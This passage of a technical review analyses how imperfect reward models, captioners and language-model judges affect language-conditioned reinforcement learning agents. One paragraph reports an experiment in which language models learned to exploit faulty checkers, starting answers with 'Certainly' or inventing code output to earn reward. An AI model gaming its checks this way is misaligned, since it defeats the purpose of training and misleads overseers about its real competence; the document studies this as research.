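where r is the task's own reward, s′ is the next state, E is an average over possible next states and γ discounts later rewards. In other words, the best available step must be worth at least as much as the estimate for the current state.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the current state has a true value of 0.81, and the best next state has a value of 0.9. If a false positive raises h(s) from 0.81 to 0.9, the left side is still at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the condition fails.

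The condition matters because of an earlier theorem about learning with heuristics, which splits the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy into two parts. One part arises because the agent hasn't yet mastered the altered rewards, and the other, the bias, because the altered rewards differ from the true ones. The upper bound on the bias has two terms:

- how far h falls below the true value, added up along the best policy's path;
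- how far h exceeds the best value attainable under the altered rewards, added up along the agent's own path.

The second term is never positive when the heuristic is pessimistic. It can grow when the heuristic overestimates, because the agent seeks out states with inflated estimates and so collects more of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives, unlike false negatives, widen the bound.

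The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because a false negative can break the same condition. Suppose h(s) is correct at 0.81, but the reward model misses a success in the only useful next state, so h(s′) is 0. The left side of the condition is then 0, which is less than 0.81. A heuristic that is zero everywhere is pessimistic, but one that is correct in some states and too low in others may not be. A wider upper bound also doesn't imply a larger loss. The argument gives a reason to avoid overestimates, but it doesn't show that false negatives are safe when they occur in only some states.

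### Rewards from a vision-language model

Huang and colleagues used a model that turns the agent's behaviour and the instruction into vectors. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. To test this measure, the researchers altered correct pairs by running the behaviour backwards or putting "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two episodes and their two instructions, then swapped the order or cut off half in only the behaviour or only the instruction. The altered pairs still scored high, although training had included similar pairs as negative examples. However, removing only the second half of the instruction is a questionable test, because the behaviour still fulfils what remains and a high score is therefore correct.

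They then trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards; in Minigrid, where the agent had to visit objects in a set order; and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The scores combine success rates over all the instructions. The vision-language rewards in the table come from a model that evaluates one video frame at a time.

| Rewards besides the task's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
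|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity (a bonus for novel observations) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision-language | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language, corrected | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Vision-language, corrected, with curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected vision-language reward was worse than no extra reward in all three environments. False positives can't be the only cause, because in Minigrid the model also missed many successes. In Crafter, the fixed instructions were also a handicap because they gave no guidance for a zombie attack.

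Good test scores didn't prevent the problem. The Crafter reward model had a precision of 0.98 on held-out data, which came from expert players, whereas a learning agent reaches states that experts avoid. (The F1 of 0.76 reported beside it is inconsistent with a precision and recall of 0.98 each, so these figures need some caution.)

To test the two errors separately, Huang and colleagues corrupted a perfect reward in two ways. The false negative version removed x% of the rewarding states. The false positive version kept every real reward and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives did more damage, but x means something different in each version. For example, if a map had 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 point each, setting x to 20 would remove 2 of the 10 available points in the false negative version. In the false positive version, it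 would add 200 rewards worth 20 points in total, twice the value of all the real ones.

In a further experiment in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with curiosity alone always learned to leave through the right door. When it also earned small rewards for coming near each target, its success rate fell to 73%, and it fell off cliffs more often because some ledges were close to targets. When it could earn rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones, its success rate fell to 17%, and it kept walking to the door without the key.

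Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives, treating the agent with only a curiosity reward as one whose instruction reward misses every success. But the agent with neither reward failed every time, and adding a perfect instruction reward raised its success to 100%. Missing instruction rewards were harmless here only because curiosity gave the agent another reason to explore, whereas in LE2 and IMAGINE the classifier supplies the policy's only reward.

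### A correction for frequent rewards

The correction in the table, called BiMI, pays for instruction l after behaviour τ

reward = max( 1[similarity(l, τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0 )

The bracket is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise, and the agent can earn the reward only once per instruction. The threshold is set low enough for about 90% of known correct pairs to pass, which limits false negatives but not false positives. The term p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the model detects "climb the ladder" at 40% of steps, correctly or not, the reward drops to 0.6, compared with 0.98 if it detects it at 2%.

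In Minigrid, the threshold alone raised the score from 12.4 to 31.2 and the full formula raised it to 37.5, still well below the 55.5 for curiosity alone. In Crafter, the threshold helped slightly (from 9.4 to 10.7), but subtracting p(l) lowered the score to 8.0. Crafter players have to drink repeatedly to survive, and the formula gives less reward for frequent events. It would also reduce the reward for an autotelic agent's broad goals. An agent often achieves "Grasp any living thing" because the goal is easy to satisfy, so frequent success is not evidence that the classifier is wrong.

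### When missing rewards are the problem

Research on language models gives the clearest evidence that false negatives slow learning. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn mathematics by trial and error. A program compares each final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. Two other language models re-examined 226,000 answers that the program had rejected, and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The program had rejected these mostly because of differences in wording, formatting or notation. A manual check of 200 of them confirmed that all but one were correct. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the program rejected.

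The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight receive 0, the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in training, the program gave all eight answers 0 on about 50% of problems, but the language models found no correct answer among the eight on only 35%.

Rejecting correct answers does the most harm on difficult problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer. If the checker then rejects 40% of correct answers, only 22% of groups contain a rewarded answer. For a problem the model solves half the time, the same checker reduces the share only from nearly 100% to 94%.

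TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only rejected answers. It raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% for one base model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a benchmark of answers chosen because they are hard to check. On three other benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8. Xu and colleagues also selected training problems that had produced false negatives, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of problems.

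They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a policy changes more at each step when no rewards are missing. A larger change isn't necessarily an improvement, so the training results are better evidence. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it must add some false positives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, notes that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. Whatever the rate, accepting more answers helped on balance here.

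### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what random errors do to GRPO. Their central quantity is

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

where the true positive rate is the same as recall. The invented classifier with 100 judgements at the start of this report has a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 10/80, so its J is 0.625. If p is the share of wrong answers, their model predicts that p falls at a speed proportional to

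(J / σ) · p² (1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the policy improves and eventually reaches the same final accuracy as with perfect rewards. If J is zero it learns nothing, and if J is negative it gets worse.

The two errors lower J equally but affect σ differently. A checker that wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and one that wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones both have a J of 0.8. When 5% of answers are correct, the formula gives learning about 2.2 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. When 95% are correct, learning is about 2.2 times as fast with the false positives. In both cases, the error that affects the more common kind of answer does more harm, for much the same reason as in the robot arm experiment.

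This seems to conflict with the finding in *TinyV* that false negatives do the most harm early in training. But the formula assumes unlimited samples, so some correct answer is always left to reward. With eight samples, a single false negative can leave the only correct answer unrewarded.

In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, the two kinds of error differed modestly in how much harm they did. Gupta and Joshi report that training with a J of 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward. Noise therefore lowered the score by 4.8 and 6.2 points respectively, a larger effect than the 1.4-point difference between the two.

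The asymmetry can also disappear. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the rewards of a whole group of answers at once. With a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, correct answers still score higher than incorrect ones in 63% of cases, lower in 3% and the same in 34%. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, apart from the effect of a small formatting penalty.

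### Errors that the policy can find

A learned classifier's errors depend on the state rather than occurring at random, so an agent can learn to seek them out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers to study such errors. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word, and its accuracy levelled off at about 64%, compared with 86% with a correct checker. Another checker accepted any answer that contained "python". The model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

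The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Inventing a program's output interferes with arithmetic, while starting an answer with "Certainly" doesn't. The initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. A checker that accepted answers close to the correct one did less harm than a checker that accepted only those on one side of it, even though the second made fewer errors at first.

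Systematic false negatives mostly caused delay. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, because some correct answers still earned a reward. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects everything in a domain, the model can't learn that domain. Similarly, an autotelic agent couldn't learn a goal if its classifier never recognised success at it, for example because a partner had left out descriptions of it.

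False positives that the policy doesn't learn to exploit can be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that wrongly accept some faulty programs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet the share of false positives stayed flat in two model families and drifted down in a third.

### Agents that can choose another goal

None of these studies used an agent that sets its own goals, and the harm from both errors is different for such an agent. Huang and colleagues used a fixed list of instructions, so a false success moves the agent on to the next instruction, and everything after it may fail. An autotelic agent's goals are mostly separate, so a false reward for growing a lamp needn't prevent it from learning to grasp a cat. However, the pessimism argument depends on a true task reward that remains alongside the heuristic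 and can gradually replace it, and an autotelic agent has no such reward.

The agent's partner can correct false positives on described goals. Suppose the classifier wrongly rewards the agent for bringing food close to a blue lion without feeding it. The agent will do this more often, and each time a thorough partner will not mention the lion growing. The classifier can learn from each omission as a negative example, so it receives more evidence against the mistake as the agent exploits it more. The partner never labels imagined goals, so this correction is missing for them. False positives should therefore do more harm there, particularly when hindsight relabelling searches for goals that the classifier accepts.

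False negatives do more harm when the agent can drop goals. If the classifier misses nearly every success at growing the lion, the goal looks unachievable, and an agent that chooses goals by its own progress, as in *MAGELLAN*, will switch to other goals. It then produces fewer episodes in which a lion grows, so the partner has fewer successes to describe and the classifier has little chance to improve. This matters mainly for difficult goals, such as LE2's goal of moving the magnet, because the agent rarely achieves them by accident.

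Using a single threshold for every goal is therefore probably a mistake. A lenient threshold makes sense for difficult goals that the partner describes, and a stricter one for goals the agent has imagined. Playground would be a good place to test this, because the simulation provides the true rewards. An experiment could flip equal numbers of rewards in each direction, separately for described and imagined goals, and compare random flips with errors that always occur in the same states.

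## Learned captioners in place of the scripted partner

A captioner is a trained model that produces the descriptions in place of the scripted partner. It has the advantage of working from camera images, but it makes mistakes. It may name the wrong object, use a word the agent has never encountered, or report something that didn't happen. A scripted partner never misdescribes an episode, so researchers who want to study errors have to add them.

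### A script that relabels failures

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended hindsight relabelling to language goals but still used a scripted teacher. The agent receives an instruction such as "Go to the green torch" and acts. If it ends up at the blue torch, the teacher reads the final state and supplies "Go to the blue torch", and the agent stores the episode again under that sentence with a reward of 1. Another teacher names a goal the agent did not reach, and the agent stores the episode under that goal with a reward of 0. These negative examples are explicit and always correct, so the agent doesn't have to treat the teacher's silence about a goal as failure.

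In ViZDoom, a simulation based on the shooter game Doom, the agent sees first-person images and has to walk to one of several objects. With seven objects in a large room, it succeeded 80% of the time with the teachers and 8% without them. On pairs of instructions, such as "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar", the figures were 97% and 12%. With five objects in a smaller room they were 83% and 73% after 16 million frames, so relabelling helped most where the agent rarely succeeded otherwise. (Each figure comes from only two random seeds.)

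A captioner should probably also describe unwanted outcomes. In a grid world with coloured goals and lava, the agent reached 63% success when its teachers left out unwanted outcomes, such as reaching red lava, and 80% when they described them too.

In ViZDoom, the agent also learned comparably well when the teachers spoke only during the first 1% of frames. But the simulator kept giving it the true reward for the instructed goal, so it could continue learning from its own successes. An autotelic agent doesn't receive such a reward.

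### A captioner that the agent trains itself

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the script with a network that learns from the agent's own successes. When the environment confirms that the agent has fulfilled an instruction, that instruction is a correct caption of the final state. The network trains on these pairs of states and instructions to produce an instruction from a state. After a failed episode, it generates a substitute instruction to relabel the episode.

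The HIGhER agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid with ten objects and followed instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". It began using its captioner after 1,000 successes, when about 18% of the captioner's instructions were right. That figure reached 78% after five million steps. An agent with a perfect scripted describer quickly learned to pick the correct object 40% of the time, and HIGhER soon came close to that rate. An agent without relabelling still succeeded about 10% of the time after five million steps.

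To test how much caption noise the agent could tolerate, Cideron and colleagues returned to the scripted describer and swapped each of the four attributes (shade, size, colour and type) with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50%, only one instruction in sixteen was entirely correct, yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect instructions. Half the attributes were still right on average, and the errors were random, so they partly cancelled out over many episodes. A captioner with consistent errors, such as always mistaking blue for green, would be a harder test.

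The effect of a wrong caption also depends on what checks the new instruction. The paper's abstract describes giving relabelled episodes a positive reward, but its algorithm recomputes the reward for the substitute instruction. If the environment does this, a wrong caption gets a reward of 0 and can't produce a false positive. The noise result would then be weak evidence about an agent that has to trust its captions.

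HIGhER has nothing to learn from until the agent succeeds at some goals. Successes are common in this grid because an agent that picks up objects at random picks the right one about one time in ten. If the agent reached a goal by chance only once in 100,000 episodes, collecting 1,000 examples would take 100 million episodes. Successes at easy goals help with hard goals only through the words the two kinds of goal share. In Playground, grasping cats could teach the captioner "red" and "cat" but not "grow".

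In *ETHER*, Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) object to this dependence on chance successes. They separate two functions that hindsight relabelling needs, one that turns a state into a goal it satisfies and one that checks whether a state satisfies a given goal. In IMAGINE, the partner supplies the first and the learned reward is the second. If an agent trained both only to maximise reward, the second could return "yes" for every state and goal, and the first could produce the same few sentences for every state. Every relabelled episode would then count as a success, and the agent would learn nothing useful.

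ETHER prevents this with a game between two networks. A speaker describes a state, and a listener has to find that state among 64 others or report that it is absent. If the speaker describes every state the same way, the listener can't tell them apart, and a listener that always accepts loses the rounds in which the state is missing. Denamganaï and colleagues prove that the game rules out both failures. But the networks invent their own language, which the agent then has to link to the words of its instructions by tracking which objects and words occur together. The match was imperfect, though in BabyAI the agent still learned from fewer episodes than the baselines.

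### Rewarding a caption that resembles the goal

ELLM, which Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) presented in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, uses captions to calculate the reward itself. A captioner puts the current state into words, and a language model suggests goals such as "chop tree". After the agent acts, another captioner describes what changed. A sentence encoder E turns the caption c and the goal g into vectors, and the agent receives

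reward = cos(E(c), E(g)) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

If the language model has suggested several goals, the highest cosine similarity counts. The agent can earn the reward for a given goal only once per episode.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, where the agent's actions were 260 combinations of a verb and a noun. With a scripted captioner, the agent unlocked about six different achievements per episode. An agent with the true reward unlocked nine, and agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three.

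They then trained a captioner on 847 human and 900 synthetic descriptions. Performance dropped but stayed relatively good across three seeds. But the captioner had considerable help from the simulator. Besides images, it received the agent's inventory and a list of nearby objects, and it described only steps at which the simulator had registered a successful action.

A true caption can still lead to a wrong reward. Suppose an agent with the goal "chop grass" chops grass in Crafter. This yields a sapling, so the people who wrote the training captions described the step as collecting a sapling, and the trained captioner does the same. Its caption, "You collected a sapling from the ground", is not similar enough to "chop grass" to pass the threshold, so the agent receives a reward of 0. This happened every time the agent chopped grass, although the average false negative rate was 11%.

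False positives were common between achievements that shared words such as "wood" or "stone". For example, if the agent makes a wooden sword when the goal is a wooden pickaxe, the caption may be similar enough to the goal to earn the reward. This probably did little harm to ELLM's results, because Du and colleagues counted how many different things the agent achieved, and a sword counted even if the goal was a pickaxe. But an autotelic agent with the goal of making a pickaxe would learn to make swords instead. False successes did more harm in the noise study by Huang and colleagues, which included a variant of ELLM.

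The captioner's vocabulary limits the rewards as well. One of Du and colleagues' later tasks was to plant two plants in a row. The captions could not express a row, so they were the same whether the plants were side by side or far apart, and a reward based on them could not favour the row. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), describes this loss of information as a key challenge whenever an agent's observations are converted into language. IMAGINE's failure on the flower goals had a similar cause.

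### One wrong word, two wrong labels

A wrong caption affects the reward for one step in ELLM, but in IMAGINE it would enter the classifier's training data and could affect every later classification. Suppose a captioner replaced the partner and sometimes output "grasp red dog" when the hand held a red cat. Each mistake would produce a false label of 1 for "grasp red dog" and, because the caption omitted the cat, a false label of 0 for "grasp red cat".

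Say the agent ends 1% of episodes holding a red cat and 1% holding a red dog, and the captioner calls 10% of the cats dogs, at random. One in eleven positive examples for "grasp red dog" is then a cat. Cats also make up about 0.91% of the negatives. Once IMAGINE has resampled its data so that one example in five is positive, the classifier's output for "grasp red dog" when the hand holds a cat is

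(0.2 × 1/11) / (0.2 × 1/11 + 0.8 × 0.0091) = 0.71

This output is above 0.5, so an agent with the goal "grasp red dog" would reward itself for grasping a cat. On the raw data, the output would be only 0.10. With resampling, an error rate just over 4% is enough to cause the false reward.

By contrast, leaving cats out of the captions hardly matters, since the output for "grasp red cat" stays above 0.99 when the hand holds one. Resampling protects rare goals from omissions but not from wrong captions. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would solve the problem here, but not if the captioner got 20% of the cats wrong.

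Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, found a similar asymmetry with a pretrained captioner. Their agent could lift things in a simulated house but didn't know the names of ten objects, such as a plane and a banana. It lifted objects in about 10,000 episodes, and Flamingo, a large vision-language model, labeled each episode by answering "What is this object?" about its last image. The agent then learned by imitating its own labeled episodes, without a reward function.

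| Source of the labels | Labels with the right name | Success at lifting the named object |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 100% | 97.9% |
| Flamingo, question only | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Flamingo, with 32 examples | 77.2% | 52.9% |

Before this training, the agent succeeded 7.1% of the time. The examples made Flamingo's labels more accurate but made the agent perform worse. When Flamingo was unsure, the examples led it to guess one of the ten names, and its wrong guesses taught the agent to lift the wrong thing. Without the examples, its mistakes were often irrelevant to the task, such as "a raycasting object", and did little harm because no instruction used those words.

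Dropping the half of Flamingo's labels with the lowest confidence raised success from 52.9% to 78.6% with examples, but only from 64.4% to 66.1% without them. A captioner that gives no label when its confidence is low therefore seems better than one that always gives a label, provided the agent doesn't treat a missing label as failure.

Flamingo also gave labels that were true but unhelpful. When Sumers and colleagues asked whether an object was food or a toy, Flamingo often called the computer-drawn fruit a toy because the fruit looked like toy food. Success was 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A few examples of the intended meaning raised success to about 83%.

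### Relabelling a robot's demonstrations

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, used a captioner on a real robot. People had steered the robot through 80,000 episodes of kitchen tasks, following 551 standard commands. Annotators described 2,800 of these episodes in their own words, and the researchers used the descriptions to adapt CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Their method, DIAL, chose labels for the remaining episodes from a list of 18,719 sentences. The robot learned by imitation and was tested on 60 instructions it had not trained on.

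| Labels that DIAL added | Number | Accurate | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | n/a | 42.5% |
| Ten best matches per episode | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Best match per episode | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Ten labels per episode were worse than none. The last two rows differ by only three of the 80 trials each policy performed, so they don't show whether stricter selection had begun to do more harm than good. DIAL could still use the labels when almost a third of them were wrong, but every episode was a competent human demonstration. An exploring agent's episodes contain far more accidents and half-finished actions, which are harder to describe. DIAL is also limited to the labels on its fixed list, and since both the annotators and CLIP were given only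 the first and last images, neither could describe how the robot did something.

### Captions that echo the goal

Recent vision-language models can describe whole videos in free language, but they can also repeat what the prompt suggests. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model used to describe images of robot tasks. When the prompt contained a goal such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the captions repeated the goal's wording even before the robot had done anything. A reward based on the similarity between caption and goal would then be high even when the drawer was still closed.

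Zhang and colleagues therefore phrased goals as end states, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", but the model still invented progress. It described a peg as partially inserted while the peg lay on the table. They compared three prompts on 18 pairs of images from successful episodes, in which the later image should score higher:

- with the goal in the prompt, the scores rose for 12 pairs;
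- with a request to describe the scene and no goal, they also rose for 12;
- with a request to list only completed actions, or else to answer "No actions completed", they rose for none, because the model gave that answer for every image.

Comparing the images with the goal directly in CLIP worked for 13 of the 18 pairs, against 12 with captions, and was about 400 times faster. A difference of one pair means little with so few pairs and one small captioner. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with CLIP, so they didn't measure how echoing captions would affect a policy.

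Echoing the goal given in the prompt is potentially worse than an ordinary naming error, because the captioner could then report success at any goal the agent adopts, including impossible ones such as "grow red lamp". Confusing cats with dogs affects only a few goals. The partner in LE2 and IMAGINE can't echo the goal because it describes the outcome without knowing what the goal was. Leaving the goal out of a captioner's prompt prevents the error in the same way.

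Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, do this when they relabel a robot's failures. Their robot makes eight attempts at each instruction and trains on them with GRPO. If nearly all eight fail, a much larger vision-language model watches one failed attempt. The model is given a list of the objects in the scene but not the original instruction. It either describes what the robot accomplished or rejects the attempt if it contains nothing meaningful. In a separate query, the model scores all eight attempts against the new description, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if unsure. An attempt to put a green container in a bowl might become a success at "put the tape in the bowl".

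GRPO is an on-policy method, so training has to correct for the robot having acted under a different instruction. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios from all earlier steps. Here the median product was about two in a trillion, which would erase most of the training signal. Xu and colleagues instead corrected each step separately, accepting a small bias.

On simulated tasks, relabelling matched ordinary GRPO with about a fifth as many attempts. It also beat GRPO with progress rewards from Robometer, which measure progress only on the original instruction. On a real robot arm, relabelling raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. In an ablation, removing the object list, the option to reject an attempt, or the separate check reduced the gains. The option to reject worked here but failed completely in *Reward-Zero*, which used different models,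 prompts and tasks, any of which could explain the difference.

A captioner can also use more than images. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) adds the robot's joint angles and gripper position to the prompt, which makes the captions more accurate. Other systems, such as LMA3, use a prompted language model both to describe what the agent did and to judge whether it achieved its goal.

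### What each kind of partner needs beforehand

A scripted partner needs access to the true state, a list of sentences and a rule for when each sentence is true. A captioner doesn't need those rules, but it does need examples or a pretrained model. Most of these studies also used some information from the environment that a script would normally read.

| Study | What the describer needed | What the environment still supplied |
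|---|---|---|
| Cideron and colleagues | 1,000 successful episodes | whether the agent had fulfilled its instruction |
| Du and colleagues | 847 human and 900 synthetic captions | inventory, nearby objects and whether an action had succeeded |
| Sumers and colleagues | a pretrained model and a prompt | whether the agent had lifted something |
| Xiao and colleagues | a pretrained model, 5,600 human captions and a list of sentences | nothing, but people had performed every task |
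| Xu and colleagues | a pretrained model and a list of objects | success at the original instruction |

The comparison by Sumers and colleagues best isolates the effect of the captions, because the agent trained on the same episodes with either Flamingo's labels or the simulator's. The 33.5-point gap therefore comes from the labels, although a current model would probably name the objects better. HIGhER's near match with a scripted describer is weaker evidence that captions can replace a script, since the environment still judged every instructed goal. ELLM's result concerns how much the agent explored, and is little evidence of whether it could achieve a goal it had chosen.

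None of these comparisons replaced the partner in IMAGINE with a captioner and measured the resulting reward function against the truth. One could do this in Playground by drawing the scenes as images, training a captioner on them and keeping the script only for scoring. The classifier might correct some of the captioner's random mistakes, but it would probably learn the systematic ones. Comparing the captioner with a script that has the same number of random errors would show how much the pattern of errors matters.

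The captioner would also have to be worth training. Du and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments, training one may be less efficient than collecting demonstrations or writing the reward by hand. People's descriptions could also train the reward classifier directly. A captioner makes more sense if it can describe many more episodes than people would, or if a pretrained model already handles most of the words.

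## Language models as describer and judge

Training a captioner takes examples from the agent's own world. A large language model can produce descriptions from a prompt alone, and with a second prompt it can judge whether the agent reached a given goal. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, gave both jobs to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Their agent, LMA3, therefore has neither a scripted partner nor a reward classifier of its own. (The model also proposes some of the agent's goals.)

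### Two prompts after every episode

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Each episode has 25 steps. At each step, the agent chooses one of 30 to 50 available commands, such as "slice red apple", and the game prints the result in words.

After the episode, the model receives a first prompt with the whole transcript and an instruction to list up to ten of the most interesting or creative goals that the player achieved, with the step at which the player first achieved each one. This prompt leaves out the goal the agent was pursuing so that the model can't echo it. A second prompt contains the same transcript and a list of goals, made up of the goal the agent was pursuing and every description the model has just written. The model decides whether the player achieved each goal, and when. The agent adopts a description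 as a goal only if the model confirms in this second step that the player achieved it.

Both prompts include worked examples. One example in the judging prompt pairs an impossible goal, "cook an omelet", with the answer "no", because the game has no omelet. IMAGINE's reward function was never trained on labels for impossible goals.

The kitchen starts in the same state every time, so the agent can store the commands that achieved a goal and replay them later. If it finds several command sequences for one goal, it keeps the shortest. Colas and colleagues chose this very simple form of learning to limit the number of episodes and therefore the cost of using the language model.

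An omission does less harm in LMA3 than in IMAGINE because LMA3 doesn't count unmentioned goals as failures. When the model leaves out an achievement, the agent misses a chance to learn but stores no false label. The judge works from the whole episode instead of the final state, so it can handle goals such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

Part of the scripted partner remains, however, because CookingWorld prints a true sentence about every action and the language model only has to select, combine and rephrase these sentences. An agent that receives numbers or camera images would need something else to put them into words.

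### Goals the agent reached but the model didn't name

To check whether LMA3 learned skills that people might want, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 test goals, mostly by combining commands with objects, as in "slice the red apple" and "open the fridge". One goal was to prepare the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook and eat the meal. A script measured success. LMA3 never received the list, but a comparison agent trained on these 69 goals, using a script that detected when it achieved each one.

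LMA3 learned to reach a large share of the test goals. Colas and colleagues then ran the script over the agent's stored command sequences, without any further play. With these corrected labels, success rose to 98%, averaged over five runs, against 100% for the comparison agent. The agent had already achieved nearly all the test goals, but the model had sometimes described other things about those episodes. This isn't surprising, since the model was prompted for the most interesting achievements and opening a fridge is rarely one of them. The 98% is therefore evidence of how widely the agent explored, but only weak evidence of how well the model describes.

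Removing parts of the system hardly changed this figure, which stayed between 96% and 99%, but changed the variety of goals. Variety fell sharply when the researchers took the step-by-step reasoning out of the prompts. It rose and stayed higher when they replaced the simple examples in the describing prompt with more abstract ones, such as "open three containers". Letting the model propose goals added only a little variety.

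The full version collected about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. The number of different skills must be lower, because the model can call the same piece of furniture a "kitchen cabinet" in one goal and a "cupboard" in another. Some goals go well beyond the test list, such as using all three types of potato in one dish.

One run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240, and all the experiments together took 550,000 model calls and cost about $4,400. Colas and colleagues estimate that training a neural network policy would take around a million episodes and cost more than $22,000 per run at the same prices. They suggest distilling the language model into a smaller reward function. The agent would then train a classifier on a partner's labels again, with the language model as the partner.

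### What a 9% error rate means

Colas and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 100 episodes, and found that it missed 9% of successes and accepted 9% of failures. With 56 successes and 44 failures, these rates correspond to the following counts:

| | Judged achieved | Judged not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 51 | 5 | 56 |
| Not achieved | 4 | 40 | 44 |

Precision is 51 out of 55, or 0.93. But this figure holds only if the agent succeeds about as often as it did in the sample. Let π be the share of attempts that succeed, t the share of successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Then

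precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If only 5 attempts in 100 succeed, the judge accepts about 4.6 of the 5 successes and 8.6 of the 95 failures, so precision falls to 0.35. Nearly two in three rewards then go to failed attempts, although the judge's error rates have not changed.

Four errors in 44 failures are also too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so precision is very uncertain when successes are rare. The table assumes that the judge recognises 91% of successes.

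| Attempts that succeed | Precision if f = 4% | Precision if f = 9% | Precision if f = 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

An unbalanced test set can give a useless judge a high accuracy score. *FailBench* re-examined RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures. The model's developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, the model labelled 58 as failures.

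In LMA3, the share of judged goals that the agent has actually achieved depends on where the goals come from. When the judge checks a description, the model has already picked out something that probably happened, so most candidates are true and precision stays high. This is an advantage over IMAGINE's relabelling, which searches through 40 candidate goals when the state may satisfy only one or two. When the judge checks the goal the agent was pursuing, the share is the agent's own success rate, which can easily be 5% or less for a hard goal.

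LMA3 keeps the shortest command sequence for each goal, which probably makes false positives worse. Suppose the agent has a correct sequence for slicing and frying a potato, and the judge later accepts an episode in which the agent only sliced it. The incomplete sequence is shorter, so it replaces the correct one. If each accepted claim has a 7% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim among 20 is 77%. The good results on the test goals suggest that this did little damage to simple skills, but it could do more damage to skills with several steps.

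Colas and colleagues also used the judge to measure how many of its own goals the agent had mastered. By that measure, an agent that achieved none of its goals would still score about 9%. The bias is probably larger for goals the agent has stored. Replaying the same commands in the same kitchen gives much the same transcript, so the judge is likely to repeat any mistake that led the agent to store the goal.

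### Checking a model with itself

The second prompt should catch some of the describer's mistakes. LMA3 runs the describer with high randomness and the judge with none, so the judge may well reject a false description that came from an unlucky sample. But if the model misreads a transcript the same way each time, it will write a false description and then accept it.

Suppose one description in ten is false. If the judge accepts 9% of the false ones, as it did with the failures in the labelled episodes, about 1% of the accepted descriptions will be false. If it shares half of the describer's mistakes, about 6% will be. The error table can't show which case is closer, because it doesn't give a separate rate for false descriptions written by the same model that judges them.

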